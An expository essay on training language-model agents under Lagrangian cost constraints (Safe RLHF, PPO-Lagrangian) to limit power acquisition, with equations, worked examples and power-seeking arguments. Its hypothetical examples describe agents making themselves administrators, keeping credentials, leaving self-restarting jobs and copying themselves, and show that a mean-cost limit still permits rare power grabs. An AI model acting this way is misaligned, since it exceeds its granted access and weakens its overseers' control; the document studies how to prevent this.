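# Limiting power acquisition with Lagrangian cost constraints in RLHF

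## Constrained RLHF and the reason to give power its own cost

Constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback (constrained RLHF) trains a language model to be helpful while keeping a second learned score, the cost, below a limit. Safety work has usually used the cost to measure how harmful an answer is. The same method could in principle limit how much access, money, influence or ability to persist an AI system gains for itself while it works. No one seems to have published a training run that does this with a language model, so most claims about it rest on runs with other costs and on argument.

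### From comparisons to a trained policy

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model just continues whatever text it receives. RLHF helps train it to answer people in ways they like. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the work into three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers so that it follows instructions. They then ask people to choose between pairs of answers to the same prompt, and train another network, the reward model, to predict these choices. Finally, they have the language model answer new prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts with comparisons, and 31,000 prompts for the last step.

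The reward model gives a single number $R(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Its training usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 2 predicts that about 88% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding 100 to every score doesn't change them. This is harmless for a reward, which training only pushes upward, but a limit such as "cost at most 2" has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point. Training a cost model from comparisons therefore requires extra information, such as labels that mark individual answers as safe or unsafe.

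The model in training is the policy, written π: a rule that gives each possible response or action a probability. A common algorithm for updating it is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one step. Many small steps can still carry it a long way, so developers also subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

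Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy. The penalty limits this drift because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that optimizes hard against it begins to exploit its mistakes. Lambert lists symptoms such as repeated text, sudden switches of language, and readable mathematics with badly wrong answers. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that β "prices movement away from the reference distribution".

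An episode is one complete run. In standard RLHF, it consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer has no effect on the next prompt. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, an episode is a long chain of situations and actions. A language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results also has episodes of this kind, and its reward and cost depend on the whole chain.

### The limit and its price

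A constrained decision problem asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most some limit $b$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le b$$

$C$ is the cost of an episode, and higher is worse. The expectation is a mean over all the episodes that the policy produces, so single episodes may exceed $b$. A standard way to attack the problem, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out in one line, folds the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

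$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - b\big)$$

The inner minimum over λ depends on whether the policy's mean cost exceeds $b$. If it does, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers the total without limit. If the mean cost is below $b$, the bracket is negative, so the minimizing λ is zero and only the reward remains. The outer maximization therefore selects the highest-reward policy that keeps the limit.

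In practice nobody solves the inner problem exactly. Training alternates between improving the policy at the present λ and moving λ a little:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat{C} - b)\big)$$

$\hat{C}$ is the mean cost of the latest batch of episodes and η is a step size. With PPO as the policy update, this method is PPO-Lagrangian. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes its standard form the same way, with λ updated based on the mean episode cost relative to the budget. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports the expected pattern in a language model trained with a related method, where the multiplier rose while the model's cost was over the threshold and fell once the cost dropped below it.

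The multiplier λ is the amount of reward deducted for each unit of cost. Suppose an agent can do a job quickly, for reward 10 at cost 6, or carefully, for reward 8 at cost 1, and its average cost may not exceed 2. After the deduction, the quick way nets 10 − 6λ and the careful way 8 − λ, so the quick way is better when λ is below 0.4, and the two tie at 0.4. The best mixture within the limit uses the quick way in one episode out of five and earns an average reward of 8.4 before the deduction. Raising the limit to 3 doubles the quick way's share and raises that average to 8.8. The extra unit of permitted cost therefore adds 0.4 to the reward, which equals the value of λ at the tie. *CLAUSE* (2025), on a language-model agent that answers questions from a knowledge graph, states the general result that, under standard conditions, the optimal multiplier equals the reward the agent would gain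 if its designers loosened the budget by one unit.

*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple example outside language models, comparing two controllers that limit electrical power use. One trains with a fixed weight on a rough proxy for energy use. The other has a budget and a multiplier that rises when measured consumption exceeds it, so engineers choose a limit they understand and training adjusts the weight. A meter measures the vehicle's consumption, but developers would need a trained network to score an AI system's gain in privileges.

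### What an agent with tools can gain

An agent with tools has more direct ways to gain power than a chatbot that only writes text. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) lists what such an agent may be able to reach: computing resources, credentials, identity permissions and an organization's workflows. The paper is about outside attackers who trick an agent into using these resources for them, but one of its observations also applies to limiting power acquisition. An agent may refuse to reveal an access key and still use it to carry out a stranger's request, so a check on what the agent discloses would miss that use.

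An AI can gain roughly four kinds of power for itself. It gains privileges when, for example, it has read access to a database and makes itself an administrator. It gains resources when it collects money, accounts or processor time. It gains persistence when it schedules a job to restart itself after its task has ended, or copies itself to another machine. Influence, the vaguest kind, is sway over people or other AI systems whose decisions affect the agent. A power cost would measure how much of these an agent gains in an episode beyond what the task needs. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what the task needs, since an agent whose job is to administer a server must have administrator rights.

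### Why an agent might take more than it needs

The usual reason to expect agents to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, an idea that goes back to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom and is called instrumental convergence. An agent that is switched off cannot finish any task, and most projects go better with more money, information and computing time. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts the idea into decision theory. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about, and asks what an agent with randomly drawn goals would choose. If one option leaves open everything that another does and something more, the agent is more likely to take it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent almost surely takes it. Tarsney therefore finds "a non-trivial grain of truth" in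 the thesis.

The argument may contain only a little truth. Tarsney also proves that no ranking of options by power can compare every pair and still predict what randomly drawn agents tend to choose. An agent that is content with most outcomes wants the power to avoid the few bad ones, which is different from the power a fussy agent wants to reach the few good ones. Tarsney expects the argument to predict most about agents with a real chance at near-absolute power, and he leaves open whether the goals of actual AI systems resemble random draws.

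Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank. The best-known formal support for the argument comes from theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, the theorems show that under most ways of shuffling rewards among the states an agent can reach, the agent does better by keeping its options open, and hence by avoiding shutdown.

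Thorstad objects that the step from avoiding shutdown to seizing resources is only a conjecture. He adds that if the number of options mattered most, designers could replace the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep, and most reward functions would then favor going there. He also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, and its behavior under shuffled values is weak evidence about those values. This last objection seems the most damaging for language models, because their training does not shuffle values at random.

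A power cost is justified if extra access sometimes raises the reward, because training then reinforces whatever behavior obtained the access. This argument does not require believing in a catastrophe, and nothing in Thorstad's paper rules it out. If Thorstad is right that capable models will mostly be sensible enough not to overreach, the mean cost stays under $b$, λ falls to zero, and the constraint barely reduces helpfulness. That holds only if the cost model does not mistake ordinary work for power acquisition.

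### What a general harm cost leaves out

Developers already have harm costs, and it would be convenient if one of them also limited power acquisition. The obvious candidate is the cost from *Safe RLHF*, in which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with separate reward and cost models and a Lagrange multiplier that changed during training. Annotators marked a question-and-answer pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories: hate speech and offensive language; discrimination and stereotypes; violence and incitement; financial and property crime; privacy violation; drugs and weapons; non-violent unethical behavior; sexually explicit content; controversial topics and politics; misinformation about ethics, laws and safety; terrorism and organized crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse.

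These all concern what an answer contains or encourages, not what the AI gains for itself. A few come close, such as the privacy category, which mentions unauthorized access to personal data. A network trained on such labels might well classify an agent's theft of a password as unsafe. But an agent asked to repair a backup script might give itself an administrator role because that is quicker, leave a scheduled job running under its own account, and write a courteous summary of the repair. We can only guess how the Safe RLHF cost model would score this transcript, but annotators had no clear reason under the category list to mark it as unsafe.

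Adding power as a fifteenth category would help less than one might think, because a single cost with a single limit lets the two kinds of harm trade against each other. A policy that becomes less offensive frees some of its budget and can spend it on privileges while the mean stays where it was. Separate limits close off that trade. *CLAUSE* already works this way with three budgets, each with its own multiplier, and for harm $H$ and power $P$ the objective would be

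$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda_H\big(\mathbb{E}[C_H] - b_H\big) - \lambda_P\big(\mathbb{E}[C_P] - b_P\big)$$

Dai and colleagues built their method for single-turn conversations, and they leave longer conversations and further preference categories to future work. A single turn is often too little to judge whether an agent is acquiring power. A request for a credential looks routine, and judging it depends on which other credentials the agent already holds and whether it gives this one up when the task is over. A power cost would therefore have to score the whole episode. Some later research still relies on the original setting. Two years afterwards, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* measured its results with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models.

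### Three ways to apply a power cost

If developers had a usable power cost, the approach closest to Safe RLHF would be to limit its average and let an adaptive multiplier set the penalty's weight. Developers worried about rare disasters would limit the tail instead, because one successful grab for power may matter more than a thousand trivial ones. They could do this, for instance, with CVaR (conditional value at risk), which is the average cost over a chosen share of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%.

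The remaining option is a fixed penalty, with a weight that the developers choose by hand. Mathematically, this is a small change. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which penalizes wordy reasoning in language models, derives its penalty from the same Lagrangian by holding λ constant. This leaves $R - \lambda C$ plus the constant $\lambda b$, so the limit $b$ no longer affects which policy is best. Developers who fix the penalty know how much reward the policy loses for each unit of power, but have to find out afterwards how much power it acquires under that penalty.

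## The case for a separate power cost with an adaptive multiplier

Nobody knows in advance how much reward an agent should lose for keeping a password it no longer needs. Even a hand-chosen weight that suits the start of training may be wrong later, since extra access becomes more valuable as the model learns to use it. The main argument for an adaptive multiplier is that it corrects the weight during training. The evidence that this can work in a language model comes from harm costs, mainly from Safe RLHF, in which Dai and colleagues worked out nearly every step that a power cost would need.

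### Asking annotators separate questions

Dai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full answer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. If annotators can only pick one answer as better, each has to decide how much helpfulness and safety count, and they won't all decide the same way. The researchers therefore had annotators mark each answer as safe or unsafe, then rank pairs of answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

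Annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of safety judgments when the questions were separate, against 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. This gain was modest, but the difference was larger in the researchers' own spot checks, where they approved at least 90% of the separate labels and less than 80% of the single preferences. The single preferences were also a worse training signal, because PPO on those labels made the model clearly more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

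The same conflict would arise with power, and it might be sharper. An agent that makes itself an administrator often finishes sooner, so an annotator choosing the better of two transcripts must weigh speed against access. Two annotators could agree about what each agent did and still weigh these differently. If they answer "which did the job better?" and "which took more than it needed?" separately, they can leave the trade-off to whoever sets the limit.

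### A cost model with a meaningful zero

For both the reward model and the cost model, the researchers took a copy of LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings through the Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model's loss has a second part:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

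Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of a pair and $y_l$ is the less harmful one. The sign $s$ is +1 for an answer that annotators marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The first part of the loss is the usual pairwise term, which pushes the more harmful answer's score above the other's. The second part pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

This second part sets the zero point, which comparisons alone cannot do. Suppose a safe answer has a score of −2. It contributes −log σ(2), or about 0.13, to the safe/unsafe part. Adding 100 to every score would leave the pairwise term unchanged, but the safe answer would now contribute about 98. The loss therefore keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe close to zero.

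Dai and colleagues also interpret zero cost probabilistically. They imagine an answer exactly on the safety boundary and treat each safety label as a comparison with it. If an answer has a cost of −3, the cost model predicts about a 95% chance that people find it less harmful than the boundary answer, because σ(3) is about 0.95. A limit on this scale therefore has at least a rough meaning. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) later compared cost scores with human annotators' safety grades and found that zero fell between the highest unsafe grade and the lowest safe one.

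Both parts of the loss seem to matter. Harmlessness improved much less when the researchers used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost. Without the safe/unsafe labels, the multiplier could not adjust sensibly, so the method would reduce to a fixed penalty.

For a power cost, annotators could mark whether the agent gained more power than its task required, then rank two transcripts by how much excess power the agent gained in each. A positive score would mean the agent probably gained too much. The loss needs no change, though how well people and networks can make these judgments is a separate problem.

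### From every response to the average

The researchers first wrote down a much stricter requirement than the one they trained with. It allowed no response at all with a cost above zero, for any prompt in the training distribution:

$$C(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } x \sim \mathcal{D},\ y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

A language model gives some probability, however small, to a vast number of possible responses. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* notes that such a constraint is hard to satisfy with a neural network, because the cost of every possible response has to stay below zero. Dai and colleagues replaced it with a requirement on the mean:

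$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

The limit $b$ is therefore $-d$. Raising $d$ requires the average response to be safer, which should make harmful responses rarer. The constraint doesn't limit each individual response, but developers can estimate it from a batch of samples and enforce it with a single number.

### One step of PPO-Lagrangian

After the reward and cost models score a batch of answers, PPO estimates an advantage for each token, which is how much better the outcome was than expected at that point. PPO-Lagrangian computes one advantage for reward and another for cost. The policy update uses the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Safe RLHF clips this ratio at 0.9 and 1.1, so raising a high-advantage token's probability by more than 10% brings no further gain within the step.

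This gives two losses of the same form, $\mathcal{L}_R$ for reward and $\mathcal{L}_C^{\text{PPO}}$ for cost. Lowering either makes tokens with a high advantage in that quantity more likely. High cost is bad, so the cost loss enters with a minus sign:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\Big[\mathcal{L}_R - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C^{\text{PPO}}\Big]$$

Dividing by 1 + λ gives reward 1/(1+λ) of the gradient's weight and cost λ/(1+λ). At λ = 1 the split is even, and at λ = 4 reward receives 20% and cost 80%. Without the division, a λ of 9 could make the combined signal about ten times as strong as the reward signal alone, and a policy update that large might wreck the model.

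The division creates a small problem of its own. If the KL penalty were part of the reward alone, it would shrink as λ rose, and the policy would be freest to drift just when the constraint was pushing hardest. Dai and colleagues avoid this by subtracting half the penalty from the reward and adding the other half to the cost. The combined signal is then

$$\frac{R-\lambda C}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

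and λ has dropped out of the KL term. Their β was 0.1 throughout, so the penalty kept a constant weight of 0.05. They also added a loss that keeps the model close to its original instruction data, because the data from LLaMA's first training stage was not public.

### How the multiplier moves

After the policy update comes the multiplier's turn. The standard rule, which OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* also gives in the documentation of an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, moves λ itself. Safe RLHF changes the logarithm of λ instead:

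$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\hat{C}_k - b)$$

Here α is a step size and $\hat{C}_k$ is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores, which limits the effect of any one unusual batch on the multiplier. The update includes the extra factor $\lambda_k$ because it is a gradient step in ln λ, and the derivative of $\lambda(\hat{C}-b)$ with respect to ln λ is again $\lambda(\hat{C}-b)$. Since ln λ can take any value while λ stays positive, the rule doesn't need to clip λ at zero.

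If λ = 1, α = 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, ln λ rises from 0 to 0.08, and λ becomes 1.083. If the average cost then falls to 1 below the limit, ln λ drops by 0.04 × 1.083, to 0.037, and λ becomes 1.037. The cost's share of the gradient rises from 50% to 52.0%, then falls to 50.9%. Each update changes λ very little, so its effect builds up over many updates.

The two rules give almost the same values near λ = 1, where the standard rule gives 1.08 and then 1.04. Farther from 1, they differ a great deal. If λ starts at 0.1 and the cost stays at 2 above the limit, the standard rule needs 12 updates to bring λ to 1, while the logarithmic rule needs more than 110. Starting from λ = 1, 14 such updates would raise λ above 60 under the logarithmic rule, but only to 2.12 under the standard rule. The policy would normally have changed its behavior long before that, but nothing in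 the logarithmic rule itself slows the growth of λ.

The slow start could matter more for power than for offensive text. An agent might stay well under its power limit for most of training, letting λ fall close to zero, and then find a way to get more reward by collecting credentials. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty would take a long time to return, and PPO would reinforce the new behavior in the meantime. A developer could use the standard rule for the power multiplier or set a small positive minimum for it.

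### Three rounds on a small chat model

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained on 52,000 examples to follow instructions. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompts, so annotators had real contrasts to label. In each round they sampled answers from the current model, collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran PPO-Lagrangian. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model by hand and added the kinds of prompts that had succeeded. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference policy, so the KL penalty limited the policy's drift within a round but not over the whole project.

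| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on mean cost (b = −d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size for λ (α) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The first round only required the average answer to reach the boundary between safe and unsafe. The later rounds required it to be well within the safe side and let the multiplier adjust four times as fast.

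Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the third-round model's. In direct comparisons by people, the final model gained about 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to expected win rates of about 89% and 80% against Alpaca-7B. In the third round, the model already met its safety limit comfortably, and most of the further improvement was in helpfulness. An adaptive multiplier is meant to work this way, with the constraint's weight in the update shrinking as the constraint becomes easier to meet.

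These results come from a 2023 test of a 7-billion-parameter model with almost no earlier safety training, where a fall from 53% is easier to achieve than in a current commercial model. The fall also can't be attributed entirely to the multiplier, because every round added fresh labels, new preference models and harder prompts.

The experiment most directly relevant to the multiplier compares Safe RLHF with fixed penalties. The researchers trained models on $R - \nu C$ with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Models trained with weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness for helpfulness, and those with weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but the model trained with the adaptive multiplier beat both.

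That is decent evidence that the adaptive version is easier to get right, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight could match it. The comparison included no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The setups may also have differed in scaling, since the formula for the fixed-weight runs has no division by 1 + ν. With a weight of 100, the KL penalty may therefore have been tiny compared with the cost. Some of the damage at high weights might come from that rather than from using a fixed weight.

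### What later experiments add

Ji, Hong and colleagues applied the same method to more data and newer models. Their dataset has 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels in 19 harm categories, and it grades unsafe answers as minor, moderate or severe. They trained three generations of Alpaca models with ordinary RLHF on single preferences and with Safe RLHF, which uses separate preferences and a multiplier. Safe RLHF did better in every case. For the second-generation model, switching from ordinary RLHF to Safe RLHF raised the win rate over the untrained version from 88.6% to 94.0% on harmlessness and from 84.3% to 87.4% on helpfulness. For the first generation, the harmlessness gain was negligible, from 86.1% to 86.5%. Because the labels and the algorithm changed together, the comparison supports using both but doesn't show which of them helped.

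The new categories, which include cybercrime and mental manipulation, are somewhat more relevant to power. An agent that broke into a server to keep itself running might well count as committing cybercrime. But the annotators judged text in which a model helps or fails to help a person do these things. The severity grades might be more useful for a power cost, since similar grades could distinguish a leftover temporary file from a leftover administrator account.

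*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that process images as well as text. Plain updates to the multiplier λ could make the model collapse, so the researchers kept λ between zero and a fixed maximum, which they call a budget bound. In their training curves, λ rose quickly to this maximum, stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer, oscillated as cost hovered near the limit, and finally declined to zero.

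While λ is at its maximum, it acts as a fixed penalty, and the constraint may fail. In the earlier example, an agent can work quickly at cost 6 or carefully at cost 1, and the two ways tie when λ is 0.4. If λ is capped at 0.3, the quick way has the higher net score, and the agent keeps choosing it even though its average cost is three times the limit of 2. A developer who caps a power multiplier therefore has to be confident that no task gives more reward per unit of power than the cap, or accept that the limit will not hold for tasks that do.

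*Safe RLHF-V* reports training a 7-billion-parameter model from several initial values of λ, either holding λ fixed or letting it adapt. Fixed weights did well only in a narrow range, and at the extremes the model produced gibberish. When λ adapted, every starting value led to a win rate near 70% for both helpfulness and safety. A good fixed weight for power would be hard to guess, so this insensitivity to the starting value is a substantial advantage.

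The adaptive method isn't designed to produce the safest possible model, because the objective stops rewarding lower cost once the mean cost satisfies the limit. On the researchers' own evaluation set, one model had a safety win rate of 95.7% when trained for safety alone and 57.9% when trained with the constraint. Developers who want a large margin on power therefore have to set a stricter limit.

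By 2026 the formulation had several variants. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes some that replace the constraint on average cost with statistical guarantees or with conditions on the whole distribution of costs. Its own method keeps the model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation.

### Two costs, each with its own limit

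Suppose developers have a harm cost $C_H$ and a power cost $C_P$, both on the Safe RLHF scale, where zero is the boundary of acceptable behavior and −3 is comfortably acceptable. The simplest plan would be to add them and limit the sum.

Consider an agent that writes courteous, inoffensive messages but keeps administrator rights after each job. Its average harm cost is −5 and its average power cost is +2. The low harm cost offsets the power cost, and their sum exactly meets a pooled limit of −3, so the multiplier doesn't change. If keeping those rights also helps the agent finish later work, training will favor it over an agent that averages −1.5 on each cost, because both satisfy the constraint and the first earns more reward.

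Weighting power more heavily in the sum means the agent needs more harmlessness to offset it, but the agent can still do so. If each unit of power counts three times, offsetting it takes three units of harmlessness. Harm scores have no lower bound, so the agent can keep offsetting power by becoming more and more polite.

Now give each cost its own limit of −3, with both multipliers at 1 and a step size of 0.04. The harm cost is 2 under its limit, so $\lambda_H$ falls to 0.923. The power cost is 5 over, so $\lambda_P$ rises to 1.221. The penalty on power goes on rising until the agent starts giving its rights back, however polite it is. In general, each multiplier follows its own cost:

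$$\ln\lambda_i \leftarrow \ln\lambda_i + \alpha_i\,\lambda_i\,(\hat{C}_i - b_i), \qquad i \in \{H, P\}$$

and the policy loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_R - \lambda_H\mathcal{L}_H - \lambda_P\mathcal{L}_P}{1+\lambda_H+\lambda_P}$$

The KL term extends in the same way. Subtracting β/2 times the KL divergence from the reward and adding the same amount to each cost again keeps the KL weight constant at β/2.

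Dividing by the sum makes the power cost's share of the gradient depend on the harm multiplier. With $\lambda_H = 4$ and $\lambda_P = 1$, the power cost gets one sixth of the gradient's weight. If $\lambda_H$ then falls to 0.5, it gets 40%, even though $\lambda_P$ hasn't changed. Power and reward are weighted equally in both cases, so the optimum is the same, but the policy would correct a power violation more slowly while it also had a serious harm problem.

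Each multiplier measures how much reward would rise if its limit were loosened slightly, so keeping the two separate also helps developers diagnose training. A $\lambda_P$ that stayed high would suggest that the training tasks reward gaining power, and developers could look for the tasks responsible. With a single pooled multiplier, they could not tell whether harm or power was keeping it high.

A single power limit still lets an agent trade one kind of power for another. For example, it could give up some credentials and schedule more jobs that outlive its task without changing its average power cost. Developers could set separate limits for privileges, resources, persistence and influence, but they would need more labels and cost models and have more multipliers to watch.

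### Precedents for several multipliers

Language models have been trained under several limits before. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) combined several reward models and gave each a threshold beyond which its score stops tracking real quality. Lagrange multipliers set the models' weights during training to keep each score in its useful range. The paper also found that the right thresholds depend on how the reward models correlate. The same is likely true of harm and power limits, so a power limit that works alone may be too strict or too loose once a harm limit is added.

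The theory extends to several constraints without much difficulty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) formulates constrained RLHF with any number of preference scores, each used as an objective or a constraint. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) shows, for agents that act over many turns, that the update for each multiplier does not include the others, so one batch of episodes is enough to update them all. For the multipliers to have a well-behaved, unique solution, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) requires that no combination of the constrained scores be constant across the possible responses to a prompt. If the power score were just a rescaled harm score, for example, there would be no unique way to divide the weight between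 them. A power cost therefore has to measure something that the harm cost misses.

The closest experiment is in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026), which uses GRPO. This relative of PPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each with the group, instead of using a separate network to estimate the expected score. The costs are indicators, equal to 1 if an episode breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so a limit of 0.01 means that at most 1% of episodes may break it. A limit like this on power would be much easier to explain to a regulator or a manager than a limit of −3, but a forgotten login would count the same as a stolen one.

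In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model was trained to plan driving routes. It had to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and travel in the correct direction, each in 99% of episodes. The multipliers shifted the emphasis among these constraints during training. Compliance with the drivable area improved over roughly the first 1,000 steps, and around step 2,500 the collision multiplier rose sharply because collisions had become more common. On difficult test scenes, the model stayed on the drivable area 92.8% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the supervised model from which training began and 76.5% for the best fixed-weight version.

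This is good evidence for using separate multipliers instead of fixed weights, but the model still missed its 99% target. It avoided collisions in 95.7% of test scenes, and in a second stage, with synthetic scenes further from the training data, the drivable-area figure fell to 83.0%. The limit applies only to the episodes the policy sees in training, so an agent that stays within its power limit in simulated offices may exceed it in a real one.

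Girgis and colleagues also describe a problem that matters for a rare cost. GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores within the group. If developers add up the reward and the weighted costs before dividing by the spread of the total, a cost that varies little has little influence. A power cost that varied a fifth as much as the harm cost would have a fifth of the harm cost's influence, even with equal multipliers. Changing one multiplier also changes the shared divisor, and therefore the influence of the reward and every other cost. The remedy is to divide the reward and each cost by its own spread before adding them up. On grade-school mathematics problems, with limits on wrong answers and bad formatting, the corrected method got 80.2% of answers right with a 3-billion-parameter model, against 64.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. With 7 billion parameters, the two were practically equal, at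 88.7% and 89.1%.

### What nobody has tried with power

A program could check the rules in these mathematics and driving experiments. Safe RLHF used only one learned cost. Constraining both power and harm would require two learned costs, each with its own adaptive multiplier, and the policy might exploit weaknesses in either cost model.

Long episodes also make it harder to tell which actions caused the cost. Safe RLHF assigns the whole cost to the last token of a response and zero to every token before it. Its sequences had at most 512 tokens, short enough for PPO to learn fairly well which parts of a response made it harmful. An agent may take hundreds of actions, obtain a credential in the twelfth and never return it. A single score at the end provides little information about which action was at fault. Scoring each action separately would not solve this, because a request for a credential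 often looks routine at the time.

A power cost model would also need examples of agents taking unnecessary access. Safe RLHF's first cost model had plenty of harmful and harmless answers to learn from because Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers about half the time. Agents that take unnecessary access in one episode out of a thousand would give annotators almost no violations to label. Developers would have to build tasks that elicit this behavior, with spare credentials within reach and deadlines that reward using them, and what the policy learns there might not carry over to ordinary work. Safe RLHF's later rounds similarly used hand-written attacks to elicit harmful text, but building a convincing company network takes much longer than the few minutes needed to write a prompt.

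A separate power cost would require more training and computation, but probably not enough to rule it out. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* already criticizes Safe RLHF for requiring developers to train three models (the reward model, the cost model and the policy). A power cost would add a fourth, and scoring whole transcripts would take far more computation than scoring single answers.

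## What a limit on average power cost allows in rare episodes

Suppose developers solved all of these practical problems, so that their power cost scored every transcript correctly and training found the best policy within the limit. That policy might still take power it doesn't need, because the constraint applies to the mean cost, which can stay low even when a few episodes have a very high cost.

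### Why the best policy still takes power sometimes

Suppose an agent has one kind of task, which it can do with or without taking extra power. It earns a reward of 1 at no cost if it doesn't take power, and a reward of 3 at a cost of 1 if it does. Mean cost is limited to 0.02. If the agent takes power with probability $p$, its mean cost is $p$ and its mean reward is $1 + 2p$, so its best choice is to take power in 2% of episodes, for a mean reward of 1.04. The optimal multiplier is 2, which makes the two options equal in reward after the cost penalty is subtracted.

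An agent that did the same thing every time would do worse. Never taking power earns 1 and leaves the allowance unused, and always taking it reaches fifty times the limit. The best solution to a constrained problem is often a mixture. Randomizing brings no advantage in an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) notes that some deterministic policy is optimal there from every starting point. With constraints, deterministic policies are generally no longer sufficient, as *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) points out.

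The reason is geometric, and Eitan Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gives the classic treatment. A policy can be described by how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. With finitely many situations and actions, the possible lists of frequencies fill a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Mean reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so without a constraint at least one corner has the highest possible mean reward. Mean cost is also a weighted sum, so a limit on it cuts the solid along a plane. The best remaining point may then lie where the plane crosses an edge, and a point on an edge is a mixture of the two policies at its ends. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) restates the general result that an optimal mixture needs at most one more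 deterministic policy than there are constraints. A single power limit therefore needs a mixture of at most two policies, and separate limits on harm and power need at most three.

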